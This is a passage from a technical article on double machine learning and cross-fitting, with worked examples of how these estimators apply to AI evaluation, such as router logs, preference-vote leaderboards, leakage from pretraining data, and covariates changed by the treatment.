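Coverage is the share of simulated datasets in which the interval contains the true effect. Without cross-fitting, none of the 1,000 intervals contained it. Those estimates also varied least between datasets, so a researcher with a single dataset would have seen a small standard error and no sign that the estimate was wrong. Cross-fitting made the estimates more variable but centred them close to zero. With cross-fitting, boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, were clearly more precise than linear regression.

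Orthogonality mattered more in their simulation of American workplace retirement plans, or 401(k) plans. The treatment was eligibility for a plan, and the outcome was a household's net financial assets. The simulation took covariates from 9,915 real observations and generated treatments and outcomes from functions fitted to the real data. The true average effect was about $6,889.

| Score | Orthogonal | Cross-fitting | Bias | Coverage of 95% intervals |
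|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPW (this is DML) | Yes | Yes | $47 | 94.5% |
| AIPW | Yes | No | $142 | 91.1% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | No | Yes | $756 | 85.1% |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | No | No | $747 | 85.3% |
| Outcome regression only | No | Yes | $595 | 83.4% |
| Outcome regression only | No | No | $644 | 81.5% |

Cross-fitting barely helped the scores that were not orthogonal. Their confidence intervals also contained the true effect too rarely, even though Ahrens and colleagues gave them an advantage by building the intervals from the true spread of the estimates across simulations, which no researcher would know in practice. However, the setup somewhat favours DML because random forests both generated the data and served as the learner, so the learner suited the problem unusually well.

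### How accurate do the nuisance functions have to be?

With an orthogonal score and cross-fitting, the remaining bias is roughly the product of the errors in the two nuisance functions. This bias has to be small compared with the standard error, which is of order 1/√n. If both errors are of size e, then e² must be much smaller than 1/√n, so e must be much smaller than n^(−1/4).

At n = 10,000, the n^(−1/4) benchmark is 0.1. Nuisance-model errors of this size give a bias of around 0.01, which equals a typical standard error, and a nominal 95% interval then contains the true value only about 83% of the time. Halving the errors to 0.05 cuts the bias to a quarter of a standard error and raises coverage to about 94%. With only 100 units, the benchmark loosens to 0.32, but the standard error rises to about 0.1 and the learner has far less data.

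With the AIPW score, only the product of the errors in the weights and the outcome regression has to be small. For example, errors of 0.02 in the weights and 0.3 in the outcome regression give a bias of at most about 0.006. The residual-on-residual score, however, always requires an accurate prediction of the treatment.

The n^(−1/4) rate is hard to reach with many covariates. Charles Stone showed in 1982 that if all we know about a function of d covariates is that it has s derivatives, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−s/(2s+d)). This is faster than n^(−1/4) only if s is greater than d/2. For a text representation of 768 numbers, a common size, the function would need more than 384 derivatives. If it had only two, the worst-case error would shrink as n^(−1/386) at best, and reducing it to 0.1 would take about 10^386 observations, ignoring constants.

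This is why no known method reaches the required rate for a fully nonparametric, high-dimensional function, as Ahrens and colleagues note. Methods that reach it use some simplifying structure. Lasso reaches it if only a few covariates matter. With 10 relevant covariates out of 1,000 and n = 10,000, its error is around 0.08, again ignoring constants. Neural networks have similar guarantees for functions built from simpler ones, and random forests have them under restrictions on how the trees are grown.

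Cross-fitting can also relax the structural assumptions. Chernozhukov and colleagues describe an instrumental-variable model estimated with lasso, where the number of relevant instruments had to be much smaller than √n, with n the number of observations. Sample splitting relaxes this requirement to much smaller than n. With 10,000 observations, the number of relevant instruments then has to be well below 10,000 instead of well below 100.

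Software defaults may not meet the conditions of these theorems. Ahrens and colleagues cite results showing that random forests with common settings may learn too slowly for DML, and that deep regression trees can fail to converge to the right value at particular points. Researchers can rarely tell from the data whether it has the necessary structure.

### Could a better formula avoid this requirement?

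In *The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation*, Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023) asked what any estimator could achieve with black-box predictions. Their structure-agnostic framework assumes only that the nuisance estimates have errors of a certain size, not that the functions are smooth or that few covariates matter.

One of their targets was the average covariance between treatment and outcome given the covariates, which is the numerator of the residual-on-residual estimate. Let e_r and e_ℓ be the root-mean-square errors in the predicted treatment and the predicted outcome. They proved that in the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator is at least of order

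e_r² e_ℓ² + 1/n

The orthogonal estimator achieves this rate. The guarantee for an estimator that plugs in the predictions also contains e_r² + e_ℓ². If e_r and e_ℓ are both 0.1 and n = 10,000, the best possible root-mean-square error is about 0.014, while the plug-in estimator is guaranteed only to have an error of at most about 0.14.

The proof adds small bumps to the nuisance functions, arranged to create cases that produce almost indistinguishable data but have different target values. Any estimator that does well in one case must then do badly in another.

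*Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) proved the corresponding result for the average treatment effect and the average effect on the treated. The limit remains even if the distribution of the covariates is known, and even if the nuisance errors are small at every covariate value instead of only on average. For the average treatment effect, it also remains when one of the two outcome functions is known exactly. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Lower Bounds for General Linear Functional Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2025) extended the theory to many other targets, including effects in a population whose covariates are distributed differently from those in the training data. An AI developer would face this difference when using last month's log to estimate an effect on next month's prompts.

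Poor overlap makes the limit worse. For a yes-or-no treatment in the partially linear model, Jin and colleagues derived a lower bound in which the part due to nuisance errors grows as 1/δ and the part due to sampling grows only as 1/√δ, where δ is the smallest variance of the treatment given the covariates. If δ falls to a quarter, the first part quadruples and the second doubles.

These are worst-case results, so the error on a particular dataset may be much smaller. They also don't rule out doing better with extra knowledge, such as the known propensity of a randomised router. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that higher-order estimators can do better if the researcher knows how smooth the nuisance functions are. But a researcher with only black-box predictions cannot get a better guaranteed rate by changing the formula, and has to improve the predictions instead.

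### Choosing a learner

The MTurk study of pay and job-filling times shows how much the choice of learner can matter. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed 258,352 job postings with 12 learners. The covariates included hand-coded features and representations of the job descriptions produced by DeBERTa v3, a language model that they fine-tuned separately in each round of cross-fitting. They used three folds, kept each recruiter's postings in a single fold, and took medians over five repetitions.

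Some of their results appear below. R² is the share of the variation in held-out data that the learner explains.

| Learner | R² for outcome | R² for treatment | Estimated effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network 2 | 0.01 | 0.16 | −3.93 | 3.11 |
| Neural network 3 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 2.08 | 3.23 |
| Least squares | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.75 | 2.39 |
| Lasso | 0.15 | 0.33 | −0.01 | 1.35 |
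| Random forest 1 | 0.12 | 0.48 | −0.19 | 0.13 |
| Boosted trees 3 | 0.86 | 0.75 | −0.061 | 0.022 |
| Stacking of all 12 | 0.87 | 0.76 | −0.054 | 0.020 |

The estimates range from −3.9 to 2.1. Both variables are logarithms, so an effect of −0.054 means that 10% more pay shortens the time to fill a job by about 0.5%. With an effect of −3.9, the same increase in pay would shorten it by about 31%.

Held-out R² requires no extra model fitting, because cross-fitting already produces predictions for units outside the training data. A low R² does not necessarily mean that a learner is poor, because prediction error combines the error in the estimated nuisance function with unpredictable noise, and we can measure only their total. But the noise is the same for every learner, so a difference in R² between two learners reflects a difference in their nuisance error. Boosted trees explain 86% of the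 variation in the outcome and the second neural network explains 1%, so the network's squared nuisance error must be at least 85% of that variation. The boosted trees may still be too inaccurate, because all the learners may share an error that comparing them would not detect.

The cross-validation with confidence test compares learners more formally. For each learner, the null hypothesis is that no other candidate predicts better. Ahrens and colleagues kept the learners with p-values above 0.2, which left two of the three boosted-tree models for both outcome and treatment.

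Stacking combines all the learners instead of choosing one. The researcher regresses the outcome on their held-out predictions, using nonnegative weights that sum to one, and does the same for the treatment. In the MTurk data, the three boosted-tree models received almost all the weight. The stacked estimate was −0.054, compared with −0.060 from using only the best learner for each function and −0.059 from averaging the learners that passed the test. This agreement is reassuring, though all three estimates depend mainly on the same boosted trees.

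The bad learners in this example produced wide intervals. The interval for the second neural network runs from about −10.0 to 2.2 and includes the stacked estimate. However, a biased estimate will not always have a wide interval. In the simulation by Mackey and colleagues, ordinary DML was precise but biased.

Trying several learners is still uncommon. Of the 36 applications that Fuhr and colleagues reviewed, 27 used only one, and lasso was one of the two most popular. This seems risky, because in their simulations lasso without hand-made transformations of the covariates gave biased estimates when confounding was nonlinear. Gradient boosting did well across a broad range of settings, and they recommend it as a default.

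Accurate prediction does not make up for a missing covariate. Fuhr and colleagues describe a study that compared DML with randomised experiments on advertising at Facebook. DML came closer to the experimental results than a naive comparison or matching did, but it did not recover them. The study's researchers attributed this gap to targeting data that Facebook had not recorded.

### Language models as nuisance learners

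Because a language model has already learned a great deal about text, it may need fewer observations than a learner that starts from nothing. Veljanovski and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *DoubleLingo*, used language models within DML to predict treatment and outcome from text. On what they considered the best available test dataset, their effect estimates had a relative absolute error 10.4% lower than those of existing methods.

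Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to an Amazon programme against counterfeit goods in *Integrating Unstructured Text into Causal Inference*. The data covered about 280,000 enrolled products and 150,000 similar products outside the programme. In each round of cross-fitting, they fine-tuned a Mistral model with 3 billion parameters to predict, from a product's description, its complaint rate with the programme, its complaint rate without it, and its probability of enrolment. They compared the result with an analysis based on more than 150 numerical and categorical features.

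The text model predicted complaint rates less accurately than gradient boosting on the tabular features. Its held-out correlation with actual rates was 0.64 for enrolled products and 0.58 for the others, compared with 0.75 and 0.70 for gradient boosting. The estimated average effects were still close, at −1.1 percentage points from text and −0.94 from tabular data. This shows that a product description can carry much of the same information as a sales history, but both estimates could still be wrong if they miss the same confounder, such as a seller's own efforts to stop counterfeits.

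A researcher can also ask a language model for guesses without fine-tuning it. Engh and Aronow (*Using LLMs to Directly Guess Conditional Expectations Can Improve Efficiency*, 2025) studied how a seller's feedback score affects the price of gold necklaces on eBay. They had only 333 completed auctions, but 2,176 numbers representing the text and images of each listing. They gave GPT-5 mini each necklace's photographs and description, asked it to estimate the price and, separately, the seller's feedback score, and added these guesses to the covariates.

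Each guess was a predictor in a lasso regression fitted on the training folds, so a useless guess would have received a coefficient near zero. The typical error in predicting the logarithm of the price fell from 0.889 to 0.736, but the error for the feedback score barely changed. The standard error of the effect fell from 0.248 to 0.168, about the same gain as from doubling the number of auctions. The effect was not statistically significant in either version, so the study shows that the estimate became more precise but not whether it also became more accurate.

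The same approach could help when graded prompts are scarce. A developer could ask a language model how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer and use its guess as a predictor in the outcome regression.

### What if the learner has already seen the data?

Cross-fitting controls only the training that the researcher carries out. For a related method that combines a small number of true labels with many model predictions, *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) requires that the model predicting for a unit was not trained on that unit's covariates and outcome. A pretrained language model can violate this requirement if the results of an evaluation were on the internet, because they may be in its pretraining data. In that case, every fold starts from a model already trained on those results.

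The bias can be the same as with ordinary overfitting. Suppose a language model has memorized a prompt's recorded outcome and moves its predictions for both treatments a fraction c of the way towards it. The predicted effect shrinks by that fraction and the AIPW correction still averages zero, so the estimate is (1 − c) times the true effect. With c = 0.2, the effect of −5.5 points in the invented log becomes −4.4. Changing the number of folds or repeating the splits does not change this bias.

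The diagnostics can also fail when a model's training data overlap with the evaluation sample. *Large Language Models: An Applied Econometric Framework* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) shows that this overlap can make measured performance overstate true performance. It compares the problem to omitted-variable bias, with the contents of the training data as the omitted variable. In DML, a learner contaminated in this way could have the highest held-out R² and receive most of the weight in stacking.

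Some overlap between a language model's training data and the study data is harmless. The cross-fitting argument requires that, given the covariates X, the prediction errors are unrelated to the remaining noise in treatment and outcome. If the model was trained on a public benchmark's prompts but not on any answers or grades, the overlap gives it information about X but not about that noise. Published transcripts, leaderboards with per-prompt results, and routing logs are riskier because they can reveal treatments or outcomes.

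Some leakage cancels out in comparisons. *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) used language models to simulate how people with different historical experiences would have forecast inflation in 2021, although the models' training data included what actually happened. The study compares the simulated people with each other, so any leakage that shifts all their forecasts equally cancels out. It doesn't cancel out if one person's description, such as having lived through the 1970s, makes the model draw more on its training data about 2021. DML similarly requires the leaked information to be unrelated to which treatment the unit received. A leaked outcome violates this condition whenever the treatment has an effect, because the outcome includes that effect.

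The best protection against leakage is to use a learner whose training ended before the outcomes were known. Engh and Aronow checked that GPT-5 mini had no internet access beyond the images and that its reasoning relied only on the listing. The timing is stronger evidence, because the model version dates from August 2025 and the auctions ended in September, so its training data could not have included the final prices. AI developers can often arrange the same separation by sampling new answers from the models under comparison after the learner's training has ended, and keeping the grades private until the analysis is finished. For older logs, they can compare the learner's accuracy on outcomes recorded before and after its training cutoff. A sharp fall after the cutoff would suggest leakage, although the prompts may also have changed over time. They can also repeat the analysis with a learner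 trained only on the other folds.

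## Does the method work for comparing models on logged prompts?

When a router chooses a model after the user has written the prompt, the treatment can't affect the prompt, so adjusting for the prompt avoids the problems of adjusting for a post-treatment covariate. This makes routing logs the most favourable setting for DML in AI evaluation, although unconfoundedness and overlap can still fail.

### A router that prefers the large model for hard prompts

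Suppose half of all prompts are hard and half are easy. A router sends 80% of the hard prompts and 20% of the easy ones to a large model, and the rest to a small model. The treatment D is 1 for the large model and 0 for the small one, and the outcome is whether the answer solves the task.

| Kind of prompt | Sent to large model | Success rate, large model | Success rate, small model | Effect of large model |
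|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20% | 0.9 | 0.8 | +0.1 |
| Hard | 80% | 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.2 |

The large model does better on both hard and easy prompts, and its average effect on the success rate is +0.15. It looks worse in the log because four fifths of its prompts are hard, which makes its overall success rate 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66. Four fifths of the small model's prompts are easy, so its overall rate is 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72. The raw difference between the large and small models is therefore −0.06.

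Now suppose the researcher has a very poor learner, which ignores the prompt and predicts 0.66 for every answer from the large model and 0.72 for every answer from the small one. The AIPW score starts from the difference between these predictions, −0.06, and adds its correction, which reweights the prediction errors to the true mix of half easy and half hard prompts:

- large model: 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.66) + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.66) = +0.09
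- small model: 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.72) + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.72) = −0.12

The estimate is −0.06 + 0.09 − (−0.12) = +0.15, which is exactly right. The poor predictions only reduce precision. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is 0.0120, compared with 0.0104 with correct outcome regressions. Matching that precision would take about a third more prompts.

All of this relies on the correct propensity. Suppose the developer never recorded the router's probabilities, and a learner estimates them as 70% and 30% instead of 80% and 20%. Suppose also that the outcome regressions get only halfway from the raw means to the true success rates. The AIPW estimate is then about +0.10, which is much better than −0.06 but still misses a third of the effect. More data would not correct this unless the learners also improved. Because a router is software, its developer can usually log the probability of each choice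 when the router makes it. Then only one of the two nuisance functions has to be estimated.

### Training routers and ranking models

Developers can use the same score to build a better router. Most methods for training routers need data in which every candidate model has answered every query. Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025), in *Causal LLM Routing*, point out that these data are expensive and go out of date as new models appear, whereas a deployed system logs one answer per query at no extra cost. They define a model's utility on a query as the quality of its answer minus a multiple of its cost. They estimate every model's utility on every query with the AIPW formula, then train a router to minimize the utility lost by not choosing the best model for each query. Their routers outperformed existing ones on two public benchmarks.

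Tsiourvas and colleagues assume unconfoundedness and overlap, and benchmark experiments cannot show whether a company's logs satisfy these assumptions. Their method also uses an embedding of the query as covariates, not the text itself. If the old router reacted to a detail that the embedding loses, that detail is a confounder the method cannot adjust for, even though the full text is in the log.

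Leaderboards use a different kind of log. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a user sees answers from two models and votes for the better one. The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model one strength score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two models' scores. This approach fails if users prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, because no set of scores can produce such a cycle.

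Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, start from the win probabilities instead. Let μ_jk(x) be the probability that users prefer model j to model k on prompt x. A ranking score is then the average of some chosen function F of these probabilities. One choice is the Borda score, a model's average chance of beating another model. The second nuisance function is π_jk(x), the probability that the log contains a vote on that pair for that prompt. Their orthogonal score is

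F(μ(X)) + Σ (S_jk / π_jk(X)) · J_jk · (Y_jk − μ_jk(X)) − θ

where the sum runs over pairs of models, S_jk is 1 if there is a vote on the pair, Y_jk is the vote, and J_jk is the derivative of F with respect to that pair's win probability. This is the AIPW score with one extra factor, J_jk, which makes the correction larger for pairs that matter more to the ranking.

They compared this score with a plug-in estimator that used the same machine-learning predictions without the correction. The simulated data had five covariates and three possible votes (win, loss and tie), and each figure comes from 100 runs. Rank centrality, the third ranking in the table, is the share of time a user would spend on each model if they kept switching at random, with a bias towards the one they prefer.

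| Ranking | Estimator | Error, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 1,000 | Coverage, n = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | Plug-in | 0.38 | 17% | 15% |
| Borda | Orthogonal | 0.15 | 94% | 97% |
| Bradley–Terry | Plug-in | 0.62 | 9% | 5% |
| Bradley–Terry | Orthogonal | 0.25 | 90% | 90% |
| Rank centrality | Plug-in | 0.52 | 12% | 5% |
| Rank centrality | Orthogonal | 0.27 | 91% | 95% |

The plug-in estimates became more accurate with more data, but their 95% intervals still missed the true values in the great majority of runs.

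They then applied both estimators to Chatbot Arena votes on 32,980 prompts and 20 models. The covariates were the probability that a prompt was toxic and a 100-number summary of its words. Both estimators gave rankings close to one that other researchers had published, but the plug-in intervals had almost no width, while the orthogonal score gave intervals wide enough to be believable. Nobody knows the true ranking, so this application can't show which estimates are more accurate.

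Overlap is limited in data like these. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so if votes were spread evenly, each pair would get only about 174, and each correction would carry a weight of around 190. For new data, the same study derives a rule that allocates more of the labelling budget to pairs where users disagree and where the result strongly affects the ranking. In simulations, the rule cut the error by 4% to 15% compared with random collection, although the margins of uncertainty overlapped.

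Missing votes and ratings can also distort a ranking. In their survey, Frauen and colleagues mention that annotators may be less likely to rate especially difficult or lengthy examples. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) addresses this problem in real deployment logs by applying AIPW to user satisfaction, weighting each rating using the estimated probability that the user would leave one. The model that estimated this probability distinguished rated turns from unrated ones with an AUC of 0.71, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so the users who gave ratings were not a random sample. Weighting corrects for the part of this selection that the recorded variables predict. It does not correct for users who close the window because the answer was bad, unless something recorded before the answer predicts that too.

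### Does the log contain everything that influenced the choice?

Unconfoundedness is much less plausible when users pick the model from a menu than when a router chooses it using only the logged prompt, because users' tastes can influence both which model they pick and how they rate its answers.

The router example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the outcome is a thumbs-up from the user, with the same average rates as before. Half of the users are strict and approve of any answer 20 percentage points less often than the others. Strict users choose the large model for 90% of their hard prompts and 30% of their easy ones, while the others choose it for 70% and 10%. The large model still gets 80% of hard prompts and 20% of easy ones, so the log looks the same as before. But among hard prompts, 56% of the large model's users are strict, compared with 25% of the small model's. Among easy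 prompts, the figures are 75% and 44%, an equally wide gap. In both cases, the gap lowers the large model's estimated advantage by 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.06, so an AIPW estimate that adjusts perfectly for difficulty is about +0.09 instead of +0.15.

The bias is the difference between the models' shares of strict users multiplied by the difference in approval rates between strict users and other users. A researcher who suspects such a trait can ask how large these two differences would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Statisticians call this sensitivity analysis. According to the survey by Frauen and colleagues, adapting it to language-model evaluation remains largely an open problem.

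A randomised experiment removes the bias, but overriding users' choices is disruptive, so such experiments stay small. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine three sources:

- a large log in which users chose the model themselves;
- a small experiment that assigned models at random and recorded the outcomes;
- a simulator, which means running any candidate model again on a stored prompt to see what it would have written.

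They prove that the experiment and the simulator together identify each model's value, without the log. Write r(x, m) for the average outcome in the experiment when the prompt is x and the answer is m. The value of model a on prompt x is then

q(x, a) = E[ r(x, M) ], with M drawn by running model a on x

The proof depends on the answer being unrelated to the user, given the prompt. This holds in the experiment because the model is chosen at random and writes its answer from the prompt alone, so r(x, m) averages over the same mix of strict and lenient users for every answer to a given prompt. It fails in the log because strict users choose the large model more often, so an answer in the large model's style is more likely to come with a strict rating. Adjusting for the answer as well as the prompt doesn't remove this bias, because the user's strictness still affects the rating directly.

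The simulator lets the researcher learn more from a small experiment. A rating of one model's answer gives information about similar answers from every other model, so the researcher doesn't need many ratings for each model.

The theorem requires several conditions. The simulator must reproduce what the deployed model would have written, so the log has to contain every input the model received, including retrieved documents. The experiment must contain answers like those the simulator produces. The outcome must mean the same thing in each source, and the prompts in the experiment must come from the population of interest. The model must also respond to a single prompt without memory of the user. Jin and Syrgkanis say this last condition generally fails in longer interactions. *The Replay Gap* (2026) describes a related failure in multi-step agents. An agent reaches different states after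 the model is switched, so replaying the logged steps evaluates a situation that would not have occurred.

Once the effect is identified, the log can still reduce the estimation error. Jin and Syrgkanis tested this on 48 news articles summarised by 20 models, resampling a fixed set of graded summaries to build artificial logs and experiments. They measured regret, the average score lost by following an estimate instead of choosing the best model for each article. With 2,000 log entries and 20 randomised labels, regret was 0.0170 with the experiment alone and 0.0128 when they pooled it with the log. With 200 randomised labels, regret was 0.0121 with the experiment alone and 0.0128 with pooling, so the log no longer helped.

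An unbiased correction like AIPW can make estimates worse when the experiment is small, as it did in the same benchmark. For estimating each model's average value, the correction reduced the typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 for predictions trained on the log alone, but raised it from 0.084 to 0.161 for predictions trained on the experiment alone. The experiment assigned each of the 20 models at random with probability 1/20, so the correction multiplied every residual by 20, and an experiment with 100 labels has only about five per model. Jin and Syrgkanis attribute the increase in error to the resulting variance.

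A second benchmark used software patches for real bugs, and one method used the log only to learn a compact representation of each patch from its size, locality and focus. This helped slightly when patches were scored on those qualities. When they were scored on whether they fixed the bug, the method's regret was 0.04 higher than that of the best method trained on logged outcomes, because the representation had discarded much of the information relevant to that score. Both benchmarks used constructed logs, and Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any real deployment decision with a live randomised test.

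### Did each model receive every kind of prompt?

A developer can at least predict an overlap problem from the router's probabilities. The table below uses the success rates from the router example and varies only how strongly the router separates the two kinds of prompt. The standard errors assume 10,000 prompts, known propensities and correct outcome regressions.

| Hard prompts sent to large model | Easy prompts sent to large model | Standard error of the estimate |
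|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.009 |
| 80% | 20% | 0.010 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.019 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.041 |
| 100% | 0% | Effect not identified |

At 99%, the researcher needs about 15 times as many prompts as at 80% for the same precision. At 100%, the large model's success rate on easy prompts and the small model's on hard prompts could each be anything from 0 to 1, so the data are compatible with any average effect between −0.6 and +0.4. A machine-learning model would still produce predictions for the missing cases, but they would be extrapolations.

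Good routers tend towards the bottom of this table, since their purpose is to send each prompt to the model that suits it. One remedy is to assign a small share of traffic at random. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) uses such a rule, which gives each of K candidates a probability of at least ε/K, where ε is the exploration share. If a router that separates the prompts perfectly makes 10% of its choices by coin toss, it moves to the row with 95% and 5%, where an effect of 0.15 is easy to detect. However, 5% of hard prompts then go to the small model, which lowers the success rate on hard prompts by 0.01. With 20 candidates instead of two, the same exploration share guarantees each one only 0.5% of the prompts, so a single residual can get a weight of 200.

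The simplest solution is often to run both models on the logged prompts. Overlap is then no longer a problem for the answers, and the remaining difficulty is grading them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) observes that a new answer is cheap to generate but expensive to grade. The log is still necessary when a model is no longer available, or when only the original user could supply the outcome, for example by saying whether the advice worked.

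Overlap gets far worse when a researcher evaluates a new model by reweighting an old model's answers. Each answer's weight is its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. *OTROPE* (2026) explains that these probabilities are products over tokens (the word fragments that a model generates one at a time), so small differences compound. If the new model makes each token 5% more likely, the weight for an answer of 200 tokens is 1.05^200, or about 17,000. These probabilities also aren't available for many commercial models. A log that records which model the router chose, and with what probability, avoids the compounding because the treatment has only a few possible values.

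### When the treatment is a text

Researchers have also applied these ideas to treatments that are texts, such as answers, instructions or headlines. The prompt or context can still come before the treatment, but overlap is harder to achieve. Wibisono and Wang (2026) note in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that exact texts almost never recur, so there is usually no comparable group for estimating the effect of one particular text.

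Preference training adjusts a model using people's choices between pairs of answers. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that people prefer a new model's answer to one from the reference model that wrote the training answers. The reference model's probability of writing an answer serves as the propensity, and a model that predicts people's choices serves as the outcome regression. The estimate's bias depends on the product of the errors in the propensity and the outcome regression, as it does for the ATE.

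They tested this on a task with a known answer. A language model wrote film reviews, a sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, and the true probability was 0.681. They made the preference model wrong by replacing its predictions with random numbers, and the reference model wrong by using a version from before its fine-tuning. Over 500 simulations, the estimate's error was small with enough data if at least one of the two models was correct. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons.

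They then trained language models to maximise this estimate. On summaries of Reddit posts, the resulting models won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons, judged by GPT-4o, against seven variants of direct preference optimisation, a popular training method. The reference model for this task was known to be imperfect, so the advantage fits the theory. On general dialogue, the version with a Bradley–Terry preference model only matched direct preference optimisation. These win rates show that the training method is useful but are weaker evidence for double robustness than the film-review test. Xu and colleagues cap very large probability ratios during training, and with capped weights a correct reference model no longer guarantees an unbiased estimate.

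**Instructions.** Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, use DML to find the best instructions to place before a query. If people try elaborate instructions mainly on hard queries, those instructions would look worse than they are. To adjust for this, the researchers turn instructions and queries into embeddings, compress these to a few dozen numbers, and regress the residual score on the residual instruction embedding, with effects that vary by query. Because any exact text is rare, they assume that, for a given query, the effect is linear in the compressed embedding.

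Chen and colleagues' experiment did not contain the confounding that DML was meant to remove. Every query received every instruction, so the choice of instruction was unrelated to the difficulty of the query. For mathematics problems, they collected 37,185 scores from 185 queries and 201 instructions, which is exactly one score per pair (185 × 201 = 37,185). The counts also match for their other two tasks, data visualisation and data analysis.

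DML still ranked instructions better than an ordinary predictive model did, probably because subtracting each query's expected score removes a lot of noise. Kendall's tau, which is 0 for a random order and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.061 with DML and 0.044 with the predictive model for mathematics, 0.128 and 0.098 for visualisation, and 0.151 and 0.135 for data analysis. All of these values are low. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.061 means that DML put the better of two instructions first about 53% of the time. In the final test on 300 mathematics problems, the instructions DML chose led to 90.0% correct answers, compared with 89.3% for the best competing method, a difference of two problems. The study supports using DML to reduce noise in a designed experiment, but it does not show how well DML would correct a real log of prompts.

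**Headlines and other content.** Companies have years of records of what they published and how it performed. Training a model directly on such records can reward features that don't make the content better. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) demonstrates this with a question-and-answer site for academics, where answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people visit the site on Mondays. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer, which did not improve the answers, and trained a model to prefer higher-scoring answers. The word "Happy" then appeared in 21.2% of that model's answers, compared with 13.7% for a model trained only to imitate the data.

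Such records are still informative. Loghmani trained models to predict which of two news headlines would get more clicks and tested them on randomised experiments. A model trained on experimental comparisons reached an AUC of 0.82. A model trained on only one headline from each experiment, as in an ordinary log, reached 0.74 with about a quarter of the data.

Loghmani's method, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a known confounder contributes to the outcome, subtracts that contribution, and trains the language model on what remains. DML is one way to estimate the contribution, but the experiments used an instrumental variable instead, so they are evidence for cleaning the reward and not for DML in particular. In a simulation with sports headlines, the score to be maximised was

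score = sentiment + 0.1 × popularity + noise

where sentiment measures how positive the headline is and popularity is the confounder. In the harder of two scenarios, popularity fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, on the idea that sad events draw a larger audience. Training on the raw score produced headlines with an average sentiment of 0.49, hardly above the 0.45 of the untrained model. Giving the reward model popularity as an extra input raised this only to 0.52. DeconfoundLM reached 0.85, close to the 0.88 from training on sentiment itself with some noise added.

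This success depends on why popular stories have negative headlines. If sad events make a story popular and its headline negative, popularity is a confounder, and a more positive headline raises the score by 1 per unit of sentiment. But the same equations also fit a case where the negative headline itself attracts the audience. Popularity is then a post-treatment covariate, and the total effect of a more positive headline is 1 − 0.1 × 10.5 = −0.05 per unit. DeconfoundLM would produce the same positive headlines in both cases, and in the second they would slightly lower the score.

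## What goes wrong when the treated model produces the covariates?

Suppose a developer tosses a coin before each training run to decide whether it will include safety training. The difference in average harm between the two groups of finished models is then an unbiased estimate of the treatment effect, without any adjustment. If the developer adjusts for how often each finished model refuses requests, DML can give a very different estimate, even one with the opposite sign. Orthogonality and cross-fitting don't prevent this, because they limit the effect of errors in the nuisance functions, and the estimate can be wrong even when those functions are exactly right.

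### Why the score stays orthogonal

The outcome regression g₀ and the propensity r₀ are averages of observed data, so they exist whether X is the user's prompt or the model's answer. The proof that the AIPW score is orthogonal used two properties of these functions:

- For any function h, E[α₀(D, X)h(D, X)] = E[h(1, X) − h(0, X)]. This follows from the definition of the propensity, as long as there is overlap.
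- Y − g₀(D, X) averages zero given D and X. This follows from the definition of the outcome regression.

Neither property involves potential outcomes or depends on whether X came before or after D. The derivative of the expected score is therefore zero for any X with overlap, even one that the treatment changes. The same is true of the residual-on-residual score, which uses only E[Y | X] and E[D | X].

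With accurate nuisance estimates, the AIPW estimate converges to the adjusted contrast,

θ* = E[g₀(1, X) − g₀(0, X)]

and in large samples the 95% confidence interval contains θ* about 95% of the time. More data narrows the interval around θ*, whether or not θ* equals the average treatment effect.

To see when the two differ, write X(1) and X(0) for the values that the covariate would take with and without the treatment. Caetano, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"*, use this notation for covariates that the treatment may change. When a coin toss decides the treatment,

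g₀(1, x) = E[Y(1) | X(1) = x] and g₀(0, x) = E[Y(0) | X(0) = x]

If the treatment cannot change X, then X(1) = X(0), so both averages are over the same units and their difference is the average effect on those units. If the treatment can change X, the averages are over different units. Suppose x is a refusal rate of 30%. Then g₀(1, x) is an average over models that refuse 30% of requests with safety training, while g₀(0, x) is an average over models that refuse 30% without it. The second group was probably more cautious to begin with, so adjusting for refusals undoes the balance that the coin toss created.

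### Mediators and colliders

A mediator is a variable on the causal path from the treatment to the outcome, written D → M → Y. Safety training makes a model refuse more often, and refusing prevents some harmful answers. If a researcher compares only models with the same refusal rate, the estimate leaves out this part of the benefit. It captures only the direct effect, which is the effect of the treatment with the mediator held fixed. The total effect includes both parts.

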